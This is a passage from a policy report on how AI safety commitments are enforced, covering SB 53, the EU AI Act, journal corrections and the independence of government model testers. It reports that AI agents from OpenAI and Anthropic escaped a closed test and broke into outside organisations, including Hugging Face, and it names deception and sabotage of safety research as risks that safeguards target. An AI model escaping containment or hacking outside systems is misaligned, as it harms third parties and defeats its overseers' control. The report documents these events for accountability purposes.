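A contract can fill some of the remaining gaps. A hospital could require a lab to warrant that its published test results are accurate and to pay a fixed sum if they aren't. The promise has to be specific and written down. In February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI for breaking what he called a founding agreement to share its technology openly. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Musk withdrew that suit in June, before a court decided whether one did, and later sued in federal court.

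### Corrections and retractions

Journals and conferences can't fine anyone, but they can correct the record more directly than a court can. *Nature* attached a warning to a 2021 paper by Google researchers about AI-designed chip layouts after other scientists questioned its results. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum in which the researchers described their method in more detail. The dispute continued, but the journal's inquiry gave critics more evidence to examine.

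Labs publish much of their work outside journals, so corrections depend on the labs. OpenAI quickly and publicly withdrew three mathematics manuscripts, but no editor could have forced it to do so.

### The enforcement record so far

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model with that rating, against dangers like deception or sabotage of safety research, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

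OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its internal experts and test results indicated that the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release.

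Ambiguity in the framework is a stronger defence against a charge of making false statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53 penalises both, but its good-faith exception covers only false statements. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant, and it would need OpenAI's internal results to judge the model's autonomy. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public.

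The case also shows that when the law punishes a lab for breaking specific promises, the lab has a reason to make vaguer ones. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" partly addresses this.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also urge California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

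The EU's AI Office has gone further by issuing formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says the first were sent on 24 August 2026. Mills gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's date is probably right, since his firm deals with these requests directly.

By October the EU was also looking into the agents of OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a closed test,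 and the Commission could answer that the test stopped being closed when they reached Hugging Face. The companies could also point out that the break-ins happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open this month. No fine has been reported under Article 101, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which isn't yet in force. The lack of EU fines means little, because the EU's powers are four months old and big cases take years. California's law has been in force for eleven months, but the state hasn't commented on the Midas complaint, so labs don't know how strictly it will interpret their frameworks.

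### Who checks the checkers?

Officials who test models can also come under pressure. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) mainly does this testing. It cannot fine anyone, but the public and other agencies rely on its findings.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a story in The Information about a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months before to co-manage the centre. Both accounts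 rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent director since its last one resigned after a few months. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so outsiders couldn't tell if someone had.

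The EU's arrangement has a different weakness. The Commission investigates, judges and fines, but it is also a political body that negotiates trade with Washington. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The Court of Justice can correct an unfair fine, but it can't review a case the Commission never opens. The rules for outside experts are better. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer under investigation can object to the choice.

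Strict independence is hard to achieve because few people have the necessary skills. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These ties would be less worrying if CAISSI published its results and methods, with the dangerous details removed, because AISI could then run the same tests on the same models and a softened finding would stand out.
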